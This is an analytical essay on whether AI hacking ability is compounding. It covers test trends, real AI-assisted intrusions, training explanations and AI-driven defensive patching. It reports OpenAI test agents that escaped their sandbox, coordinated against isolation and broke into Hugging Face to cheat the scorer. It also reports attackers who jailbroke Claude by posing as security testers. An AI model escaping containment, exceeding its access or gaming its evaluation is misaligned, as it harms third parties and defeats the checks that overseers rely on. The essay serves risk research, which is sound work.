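Faster growth in investment can make time horizons rise faster, even without a feedback loop. If a horizon rises in proportion to spending on training, and developers go from doubling that spending every six months to doubling it every three, the horizon's doubling time also falls from six months to three.

Specialised training can also raise benchmark scores. In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. Neowin reports that it scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5. That is close to the 42% that the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra reached a few months later. General models could make a similar jump if developers added more security tasks to their training. But adding such tasks works best the first time, so the next model would need something new to gain as much again.

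Tests with a maximum score create a third false impression. In the invented example below, a model's ability rises by the same amount each year, but its score follows the S-shaped curve typical of such tests.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Gain since the previous year | – | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 |

Progress on a benchmark seems to speed up and then slow down, even though the underlying ability grew steadily. A new benchmark tends to attract attention once models begin to solve it, which is when scores are rising faster and faster.

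On a measure without a ceiling, strong compounding would make each doubling take less time than the one before. If the first took 8 months and each later one took 80% as long as its predecessor, the next three would take 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1 months. Any number of these doublings would fit into 40 months, so something would have to interrupt the pattern before then. Weak compounding, in which each gain is smaller than the last, would produce a curve that flattens. That is harder to identify, because ordinary progress also slows when problems get harder.

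The best way to separate these explanations is to compare the curve with what went into the models.

| Explanation | Shape over time | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | Steep for as long as spending grows | Models trained at similar cost show little difference |
| New data or specialised training | A jump, then a return to the earlier pace | The jump disappears when developers leave out the new material |
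| A test near its limit | S-shaped | Progress continues on harder tests |
| Strong compounding | Each doubling faster than the last | The pattern continues with spending, staff and computing power held constant |

Holding spending constant would not be enough to settle the question, because researchers might have better ideas. Developers would also need to have an older model do the improving, as in the *SelfSearch* experiment.

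Outsiders can't make most of these comparisons because they don't know how much each developer spends on security training or how much of that work its own models do. Xiaomi's figures for MiMo-V2.6 are unusually detailed, but even they combine the cost of training on all subjects. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of research and large investments in several stages of training. This explanation fits higher spending at least as well as it fits a loop within security, although it comes from a launch announcement rather than a careful analysis of causes.

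The amount of money, time or tokens a model uses per success is a promising measure because it can keep falling after the model's success rate reaches 100%. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the newer one cost 61% less and took 64% less time. Prices partly reflect business decisions, so time or tokens may be a better guide. To see whether the fall is speeding up, AISI would have to test at least one more model on the same range, but it is about to change the starting conditions.

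## What AI has done in real intrusions

AISI's tests used simulated networks that nobody was defending. Records of real attacks show what people have done with AI against working organisations, although each usually comes from one company that saw only part of the attack. In July 2025, according to Schneier on Security, Ukraine's cyber response team discovered Russian malware that used a language model to write commands during an attack.

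### Spies who delegated most of the work

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

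People chose the targets, built the scaffold and deceived Claude by posing as security-firm employees testing defences. Claude then did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, from looking for flaws to sorting stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

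Anthropic confirmed success against about one target in six, if "a handful" means about five. That rate may be enough for a group whose operators spend only minutes on each step. But Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its findings. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

All of this comes from Anthropic, which did not name the victims and could see only what the group did with Claude. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's estimate, based partly on how fast the requests arrived. Anthropic also sells Claude to defenders, so it benefits if readers conclude that they need AI for defence.

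### A zero-day exploit in criminal hands

The spies relied mostly on standard open-source tools. In May 2026 Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reported something more advanced, the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker, a criminal, planned to use it on a large scale. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* says Google stopped the attack, but Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" it.

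Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* reports that Google's analysts thought it unlikely that the attacker had used Claude Mythos. If they are right, criminals could already get this kind of help from less capable models. Google said that hackers used AI to develop the exploit, but not whether AI or a person found the flaw.

### OpenAI's test agents at Hugging Face

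In the best-documented case, AI agents carried out an attack that nobody had ordered. In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. It had reduced the models' safeguards and given the agents no direct access to the internet. The agents reached the internet through a zero-day in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find material about their test there.

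According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the worker processes that handle datasets at Hugging Face. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before either company knew whose agents they were. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The harm was therefore small compared with the access the agents had gained, and an intruder intent on damage could probably have done much more.

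OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these.

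The accounts differ on the models' goal. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that the models were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Both accounts describe an attempt to cheat on a test rather than to harm Hugging Face.

This incident is some evidence against the objection that AI succeeds only against undefended networks. Hugging Face's automated detection flagged the intrusion, but only after the agents had spent a weekend moving through its systems. The agents also found new flaws during the attack. The October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security had suggested that attackers might one day find flaws this way instead of preparing months ahead.

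Single-agent test scores would have been a poor guide to what happened. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face worker by repeating a method another agent had worked out. The unreleased model did most of the work, and the stronger Astra model took no part, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The incident is better evidence of what is possible than of what attackers can do now, because few criminals could run hundreds of cooperating agents on an unreleased model with reduced safeguards.

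### Other spies and criminals in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers with fewer resources. In its cases, which run from December 2025 to August 2026, people generally still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI stole.

A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work in that theft.

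The smallest attacker was one French-speaking activist, who took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform. The activist also used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites.

In August 2026, the Israeli security firm Dream reported that AI agents had broken into government systems in Asia. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives Dream's figures of 85 compromised accounts and more than 2,500 stolen personnel records in four days. The intruders also reached a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the hackers were probably Chinese and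 had built their tool entirely from publicly available AI agents.

Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the incident, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), so the break-in itself is fairly certain. The claim that the agents needed little human direction comes from the security firm Dream. Another security firm, Hunt.io, reported an intrusion involving AI at Thailand's finance ministry. That report has less support, and the ministry had not acknowledged the intrusion when The Record covered the story.

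### How much of this needed AI?

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that this Binance tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

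Much of the evidence from AI-assisted attacks fits this sceptical view. Anthropic found that most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with compromised credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could find new flaws, but even they used credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes an agent that picked its own targets after a single human prompt. The targets had set up their systems with ordinary care, which was enough to stop it.

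Attackers are also not known to be using the highest-scoring models. Anthropic found malicious hacking only with weaker Claude models, not with its strongest, Fable and Mythos. It says safeguards make Mythos much less useful for this purpose. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, but developers' restrictions on access probably explain part of the gap between tested ability and observed harm. That part could shrink quickly because open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models.

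An attack can depend on AI without using a new exploit. An attacker with a stolen password still has to understand an unfamiliar network, find the valuable data and get it out. Skilled people used to do that work, and a shortage of them limited how many victims a group could handle. Anthropic argues that AI's effect on the speed and scale of whole attacks is a greater risk than its ability to produce exploits.

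This seems right for the lone activist, who would otherwise have needed helpers or far more time. It is harder to judge for ShinyHunters, whose members were already carrying out large thefts. Anthropic can see that they used Claude, but not what they would have stolen without it. Anthropic also says it selected its most notable cases, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

### Whether attacks have risen with test scores

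The broadest data on how attackers use AI come from accounts that Anthropic banned. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts from March 2025 to March 2026 and scored each for risk, combining the user's apparent threat, the AI's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

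The share grew 1.7-fold in about six months. Comparing this with the growth in time horizons means little, because a share can't exceed 100% and a time horizon has no limit. At AISI's February estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, time horizons would have grown about 2.4-fold over the same period. The share could also have risen because Anthropic caught fewer low-risk users, or because it got better at recognising dangerous ones, a possibility that Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The score doesn't measure damage, since it can be high when no attack took place.

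Most attackers who used Claude did so to prepare attacks, and few used it to move around inside a network they had already entered.

| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware and other tools | 69% |
| Disguising code or files | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Weakening a system's defences | 55% |
| Moving from one machine to another | 6.5% |

The cyber ranges test the ability in the last row. Soon after this period ended, the best models could take over a whole simulated network, but only 54 of the 832 accounts had used AI to move between machines. Guru and colleagues saw a modest shift over the year from building tools towards work inside networks, so attackers' use of AI may be developing in the same direction as the test results, but later.

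The espionage group from 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many techniques. Its scaffold set it apart by letting Claude carry out one stage after another. If good scaffolds spread, many more attackers could use abilities the models already have. Anthropic says this has begun, and that people can now download much of what the 2025 group had to build.

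Totals for incidents, losses or exploited zero-days would not by themselves show how much AI has contributed. The Binance theft alone adds billions of dollars to the losses for 2026, but according to Segal, most of it needed no AI. Victims often can't tell whether an intruder used AI, and Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it. AI companies see what users ask for but little of what happens to the victims. The Hugging Face case is unusually clear because investigators could compare the victim's records with the attacker's. Until investigators can do that in more cases, nobody can say whether the harm from AI has grown as fast as the test scores.

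### Whether attackers have built a loop

Several attackers have fed results from one operation into the next. The Russian group's agents tested its malware against security products and altered it until none detected it. The cycle is fast and automatic, but each round mainly returns the attackers to where they were before the defenders responded, so it is a race between attack and defence rather than recursive improvement. People also still revised the agents' instructions when the process needed refining.

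A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic investigated came closer to recursive improvement. Its AI agents searched around the clock for flaws in security products and network equipment, and consulted a knowledge base that they built up as they worked. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. If lessons from one product helped the agents find flaws in another, they became more capable as they worked. Anthropic does not report whether the agents found flaws faster as the knowledge base grew, which would be the obvious sign of compounding.

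Other attackers used break-ins to seek more access to AI. ShinyHunters affiliates stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks. The key let them make more attempts but didn't make the agent any better. Another criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed. Success would have given the attacker a more capable agent for the next break-in, but the improvement would have come from Anthropic's training.

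The Hugging Face case is the only one with evidence that earlier intrusions affected the model itself. Agents had begun leaving one another messages in Artifactory in May, during training, and some had used Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI says that the agents behind the July message board had trained during that period. It also found that training had rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that this probing became more common during one training run. This happened by accident inside a laboratory, and OpenAI measured how often the agents probed but not whether they became better at breaking in.

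None of these accounts describes an attacker training a model on the results of their own operations, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has. An attacker could train an open-weight model on private computers, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would see it. The training might not cost much, since the Princeton-led experiment on beginner puzzles used less than $36 of computing. Victims would notice only that the attacks had improved, which could equally mean that the attacker had switched to a newer model.

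## Is the improvement specific to security or part of general progress?

If security gains compound, as the argument's third premise holds, they most likely do so inside the companies that build the leading models, which have the necessary computing power and practice tasks. But simpler explanations would also account for steeply rising test scores.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Security skill may be a by-product of general progress, since a model that gets better at reading code, reasoning and persisting through long tasks will also get better at hacking, even if nobody intended it. Or the improvement may come from developers training models on security tasks. There may also be a loop within security, in which the flaws a model finds and the exercises it builds go into training a successor that is better at both tasks.

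| Explanation | A new model trained without security tasks would | Compared with general ability, security skill would | If an older model did the security work behind the training, gains would |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | Still improve a lot at security | Rise at a similar pace | Stay the same |
| Targeted training | Improve much less | Jump ahead when developers add security tasks | Stay about the same |
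| Loop within security | Improve much less | Pull further ahead with each generation | Shrink |

All three could be partly true. Only the comparison in the last column would clearly distinguish a loop from ordinary training, and no developer is known to have published it. The evidence is much better on what happens when a developer leaves security tasks out.

### Evidence for a by-product

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack as well as it does. They attribute its skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at patching. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced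 181 working exploits.

AISI raised the same possibility more cautiously after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI said that if hacking ability is a by-product of broader gains, further increases could follow quickly. The Decoder left out the "if" and reported the by-product explanation as AISI's view. The condition matters because test results alone can't show how a developer produced an ability.

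Measures of general ability rose at about the same time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and the company's strongest models have scored above the index's earlier trend since Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a similar index built from about fifteen security benchmarks, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). The by-product explanation predicts that both kinds of index will jump together, but the sizes of the jumps can't be compared because the indices use different tests and units.

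Time horizons mostly point the same way. AISI's doubling time for security tasks was close to METR's for software engineering. Mythos Preview then far exceeded AISI's trend, but AISI calculates that including it in METR's data shortens the software doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months. Security capabilities may therefore have jumped further than programming capabilities, but the small change in METR's trend is weak evidence of this because adding one model rarely moves a trend line much.

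Opus 5, released in July 2026, comes closest to a direct test. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on security tasks. The table compares both models with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest security model at the time. The last column shows the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

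| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs in which the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| The same programs, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox, complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, exploits that could run any code | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

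Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which the earlier Opus model did not, and its success rate on Firefox exploits is six times the earlier model's. Anthropic did not deliberately train either Opus model on security, so general progress is the obvious explanation for the improvement.

The test is imperfect because it relies on Anthropic's account of its own training, and because ordinary programming material contains plenty about security. Opus 5 also learned partly from data generated by other models. If some of those models were skilled at security, Opus 5 could have picked up a little of their skill without anyone intending it.

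### What targeted training adds

Opus 5 is far behind Mythos 5 at building exploits, and general ability, at least as Anthropic measures it, doesn't explain the gap. The two models' scores on the company's general index, 162.1 and 161.3, are statistically indistinguishable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 beats all other models on some tests of programming and office work but trails Mythos 5 on security.

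Security training for Mythos 5 would explain the difference, but so could a general ability that the index doesn't measure. Anthropic asked both models to plan a 24-hour protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Building an exploit is also a long task with many dead ends, so the same weakness could have held Opus 5 back there.

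Even if security training caused all of the remaining gap, general progress would still account for 31% to 75% of the total gap on the three exploit measures. These shares depend on the scoring scale and are only approximate, but targeted training appears to matter much more for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

Open developers give more detail about their training, but their results are hard to separate by subject. Xiaomi trained its MiMo-V2.6 models on programming, office tasks, visual design and security together, with security making up 4% of the practice tasks. Scores rose in all four areas during training, and the larger model went from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. *MiMo-V2.6* describes training batches that mixed the subjects, so the rising scores can't show how much the programming practice helped with security.

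If security tasks cost as much as the others on average, 4% of Xiaomi's $2.6 million would be only about $100,000. A company could therefore give a model a lot of security practice without anything that looks like a separate security programme.

The clearest evidence for targeted training comes from comparisons in which fewer things changed at once, such as the gain that Xiaomi's small test model made from practising security tasks, or the lead of GPT-5.5-Cyber over ordinary GPT-5.5. But targeted training doesn't guarantee a benefit. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster 'Agentic' Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, was the first that OpenAI had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows no change from the previous version on professional-level capture-the-flag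 puzzles, and a rise of only three percentage points, from 87% to 90%, on flaws in web applications.

The web test left little room for improvement, and models could not see the source code, so the test would not have shown any gain in finding flaws by reading code. OpenAI still rated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with potentially "High" cyber capability, because it was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's main security tests.

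### What is public about a loop

Developers have disclosed several ways in which one model's work helps with the next, but none demonstrates a security loop. In its Firefox test, Anthropic gives newer models crashes that Opus 4.6 found as starting points for exploits, but it describes this only as an evaluation. Anthropic also uses Mythos Preview heavily for programming and generating data. Some of that data might be security exercises, but Anthropic's description is broad enough to cover many other kinds.

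Xiaomi comes closer to a self-improvement loop in programming than in security. Its AI agents turned existing code into practice tasks, and another agent looked for unfair tests by comparing four attempts at each task with their scores. A better model would presumably write better tasks and catch more mistakes. For security practice, however, Xiaomi used flaws that people had already confirmed. OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-5.3-Codex is also mainly about programming. Early versions helped debug the model's own training and analyse its test results, according to Pulse 2.0.

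A weak loop could exist without being visible in the scores. Suppose general progress adds *c* points to security ability in every generation, and the loop adds a fraction *r* of the previous gain. The gain in generation *n* is then

*g*ₙ = *c* + *r* · *g*ₙ₋₁.

With *r* below 1, the gains level off at *c*/(1 − *r*). If *c* is 10, *r* is 0.3 and the first gain is 10, the next gains are 13, 13.9 and 14.2, levelling off at 14.3. Security would then improve 43% faster than with general progress alone, but after two or three generations this would look like steady progress. With *r* at 0.8, the gains would start at 10, 18, 24.4 and 29.5, which would look like runaway acceleration for several generations before they levelled off at 50. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the data needed to estimate *r*.

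The models released after Mythos Preview provide only weak evidence. Mythos 5 came out two months later and, as Epoch AI notes, was only modestly better on security benchmarks. A strong loop with short rounds should have produced another large improvement. But two months may be too short for a full round, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made large gains later in the year. Those gains could have come from general progress, security training or a loop.

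### AI research as the wider loop

Security skill could also accelerate because AI speeds up AI research as a whole. There would still be a feedback loop, but it would run through general AI research, and hacking ability would rise along with AI's other abilities.

In July, Anthropic reported that AI was meaningfully accelerating its research but had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. AI helped mostly with engineering work and less with deciding what research to do. Opus 5 beat the company's thresholds for top human performance on all but two of its automated AI-research tasks. But Anthropic's staff, who had used it extensively, judged that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic publishes only some of its internal measurements, for competitive reasons, so outsiders can't check how far the speedup fell short of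 a doubling.

Anthropic's index of general capabilities rose above its earlier trend with Mythos Preview. This would be expected if the feedback loop extended beyond security, but more computing power or better ideas from human researchers could have the same effect. Anthropic does not interpret Opus 5's score as a sign of further acceleration, and its internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research did not jump when the model arrived.

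Skill at hacking seems to contribute little to AI self-improvement more broadly. Opus 5 is about as good as Mythos 5 at AI research tasks despite being much worse at building exploits. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, but it did not reach that level for AI self-improvement. Better hacking can help find loopholes in practice tasks, as it did at Xiaomi, but general programming and research skills probably matter far more.

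### What would limit a narrow loop

A loop confined to security would need a continuing supply of tasks that are neither too easy nor already familiar. Tasks that involve triggering known flaws are plentiful. *MiMo-V2.6* reports tens of thousands of confirmed examples from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, more than for any other kind of security task. But Anthropic has stopped using CyberGym, which takes its flaws from the same source, because the best models score near the maximum. Tasks involving whole networks are much scarcer because specialists have to design each network.

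Models may ease the shortage by finding new flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws within weeks. However, the easiest discoveries come first. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, whose maintainers had already used several other AI scanners. If each generation searches software that its predecessor has already searched, it has to be better than its predecessor just to find as many flaws.

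Some skills are easier to check than others. All 112 memory errors that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox and Anthropic reported were real, because an automatic tool can recognise such errors very reliably. Judging how serious a flaw is takes more than such a tool, but models are getting good at it. Human experts agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level of it in 98%.

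More complicated tasks often need a model to judge the result. In Anthropic's runs of ExploitGym, the model under test also decided whether its own exploit had used the intended flaw. In a loop, a wrong judgement could reward the wrong behaviour, which the next model might then repeat. Evasion is even harder to check, because success depends on what defenders would have noticed. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all the short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but performance on evasion barely changed. A loop might therefore produce an agent that is excellent at exploits but has only ordinary skill at staying hidden.

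Computing power limits how often a loop can repeat. When Xiaomi trained its larger model, attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, learning from them for 43.5%, and grading for 12.7%. Eliminating the cost of learning would therefore cut the total by less than half. Attempts also become more expensive as tasks get longer, and companies could use the same processors for products or other research.

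People still choose the goals and repair what breaks. Xiaomi's staff dealt with processor memory faults, network problems and a crash in the cluster running the security tasks. Anthropic hired outside experts to validate serious flaws before reporting them. AI could take over more of this work, but while people do it, a faster model can't speed up the whole cycle by the same factor.

The last limit may be the hardest to overcome through security work alone. If hacking depends mainly on programming, reasoning and persistence, a security loop will slow down unless it improves those skills too. That would fit Xiaomi's results, in which the smaller model matched the larger one on CyberGym but not at producing complete exploits. Practice on security tasks might improve general skills somewhat, and the loop would then extend beyond security.

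### Whether security skill could be slowed separately

ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that, while training Claude Opus 4.7, it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities, which means limiting them without limiting the model's other abilities. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model more capable overall than Opus 4.6 but similar on security. This suggests that general ability can improve for at least one generation without a matching gain in security skill, although the published comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's efforts were the reason.

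Opus 5 had no deliberate security training, yet it matched both Mythos models at attacking small, weakly defended networks in AISI's tests, which are reported in the system card. It took over the simulated company network The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. Anthropic released Opus 5 about three and a half months after announcing Mythos Preview, so leaving out security training seems to delay this kind of ability by months. The delay could be longer for advanced exploits, where Opus 5 was still well behind.

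Other developers can also add the security training that one company leaves out. Anyone with suitable tasks and enough computing power can add it to an open-weight model, and this needn't be expensive. A rule against security training would have to cover many developers, and it still wouldn't prevent the security skill that comes from general progress.

Slowing general progress would be more effective but would also slow progress in everything else AI can do. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and kept certain larger runs on hold for longer while it strengthened their security. The pause covered frontier models generally because the abilities that concerned OpenAI were in the same models it was building for other work.

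## How defensive gains could build on one another

The general progress that makes models better at hacking also makes them better at repairing software, so defensive gains could build on one another too. A model finds a flaw, writes a patch and tests it, and the record of past flaws and fixes helps it find the next one. Once a system installs the patch, no attacker can use that flaw against it, including those who had found the flaw and kept it secret. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, each round leaves attackers with fewer. In April 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, concluded from this that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (*The zero-days are numbered*, 2026).

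### From finding flaws to fixing them

Google's Big Sleep, an agent that searches source code for flaws, gave an early example of one fix leading to another. In 2024, Google's researchers gave it recent changes to SQLite, a database program that runs on most phones, and asked it to look for related mistakes that the changes had not fixed. It found a memory error, which SQLite's developers fixed the day they heard about it, before the faulty code reached an official release. By August 2025, according to Schneier on Security, Google had announced dozens of new flaws Big Sleep found in open-source projects.

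CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, traces a software flaw to its cause, writes a patch and checks that the program still works. In its first six months it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the fullest account of the whole process, says that early experiments with models such as GPT-4 raised too many false alarms to be practical. Agents reduced the false alarms by writing and running a test for each suspected flaw and dropping any flaw they couldn't reproduce. Mozilla ran many agents at once, each searching a single file, and connected them to its usual process for removing duplicates, judging severity and releasing fixes.

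| Period | Security flaws fixed in Firefox per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 20–30 |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

The April total includes 271 flaws that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found in its first evaluation. Outsiders reported 41 more, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about two-thirds of them with Mythos Preview or other models. In all, Mozilla's AI searches account for roughly 80% of the month's fixes.

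Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws "high" severity, 80 "moderate" and 11 "low". It rates certain kinds of memory error "high" without building an exploit, because it assumes a determined attacker could find a way to use them. An attacker would usually have to combine several such flaws to take over a computer.

People still did much of the repair work. More than 100 contributed code, and Mozilla describes long days over several months. When Mozilla switched to Mythos Preview, its agents got better at finding flaws, building tests and explaining the problems. That improvement came from Anthropic's training of the model. Mozilla's fixes made Firefox safer but didn't make the model more capable.

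Smaller projects have fewer people to do this work. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits therefore started Patch the Planet, a programme in which a human engineer checks every AI finding before a maintainer sees it. OpenAI gives these totals for its work with 41 open-source projects:

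| Stage | Number | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Possible problems found | 858 | 100% |
| Patches written and tested | 263 | 31% |
| Patches accepted by maintainers | 143 | 17% |

The 17% suggests that finding flaws is no longer the slow part, though it is not a success rate, because some findings were presumably wrong or duplicates and some patches may still have been awaiting review. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced a shift in emphasis from discovery to automating the whole patching process. SecurityWeek reports that human reviewers have confirmed more than 70,000 fixes from OpenAI's Codex Security tool, and the tool resolved another 500,000 findings automatically. The first figure is better evidence of repair, since an automatic resolution could also mean the tool dismissed a false alarm.

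### What one fix contributes to the next

Some defensive work stays useful after a flaw is fixed. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a model setting up custom tests for zlib, a compression library. Few projects used to have the expertise for such tests. Projects in Patch the Planet keep the testing tools, so they can run them again on later versions.

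Mozilla planned to have its agents scan every change to Firefox as developers make it. The October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security calls this general approach "continuous discovery/continuous repair", and describes a possible later stage in which organisations patch the software they buy without waiting for the maker. That could save time, but the organisations would have to judge whether a patch was correct, and it is unclear who would be liable if the patch broke something.

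These are good reasons to expect later rounds to go better than earlier ones. It is harder to say whether they amount to recursive improvement, because none of these projects has published a comparison in which the same model searches the same code with and without the records and tools from earlier rounds. The records also help attackers. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has seen signs that the model GLM 5.3 can use published Firefox patches to attack older versions.

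### Whether flaws run out

Defenders don't need compounding gains to win if they can use up the supply of flaws. Suppose a program has *S* flaws, defenders find and fix a fraction *f* of them each month, and developers add *b* new ones. The number a month later is

*S*′ = (1 − *f*)*S* + *b*.

If a program gains *b* new flaws a month and each existing flaw has a monthly chance *f* of being fixed, the number of flaws eventually settles at *b*/*f*, where fixes and new flaws balance. With 20 new flaws a month and a 5% chance of fixing each existing one, the program ends up with 400 flaws. Raising that chance to 20% reduces the total to 100. The number never reaches zero while developers keep adding flaws, but it can become small enough to make an attacker's search slow and expensive.

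In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla doubted that searching for flaws did much in practice to reduce their supply. He examined records of flaws in several operating systems and could not rule out that people were finding them at a constant rate, as they would if the supply were barely shrinking. In that case, he argued, publishing a flaw might do more harm than good, because it would alert attackers to a flaw they might never have found, while plenty of others remained.

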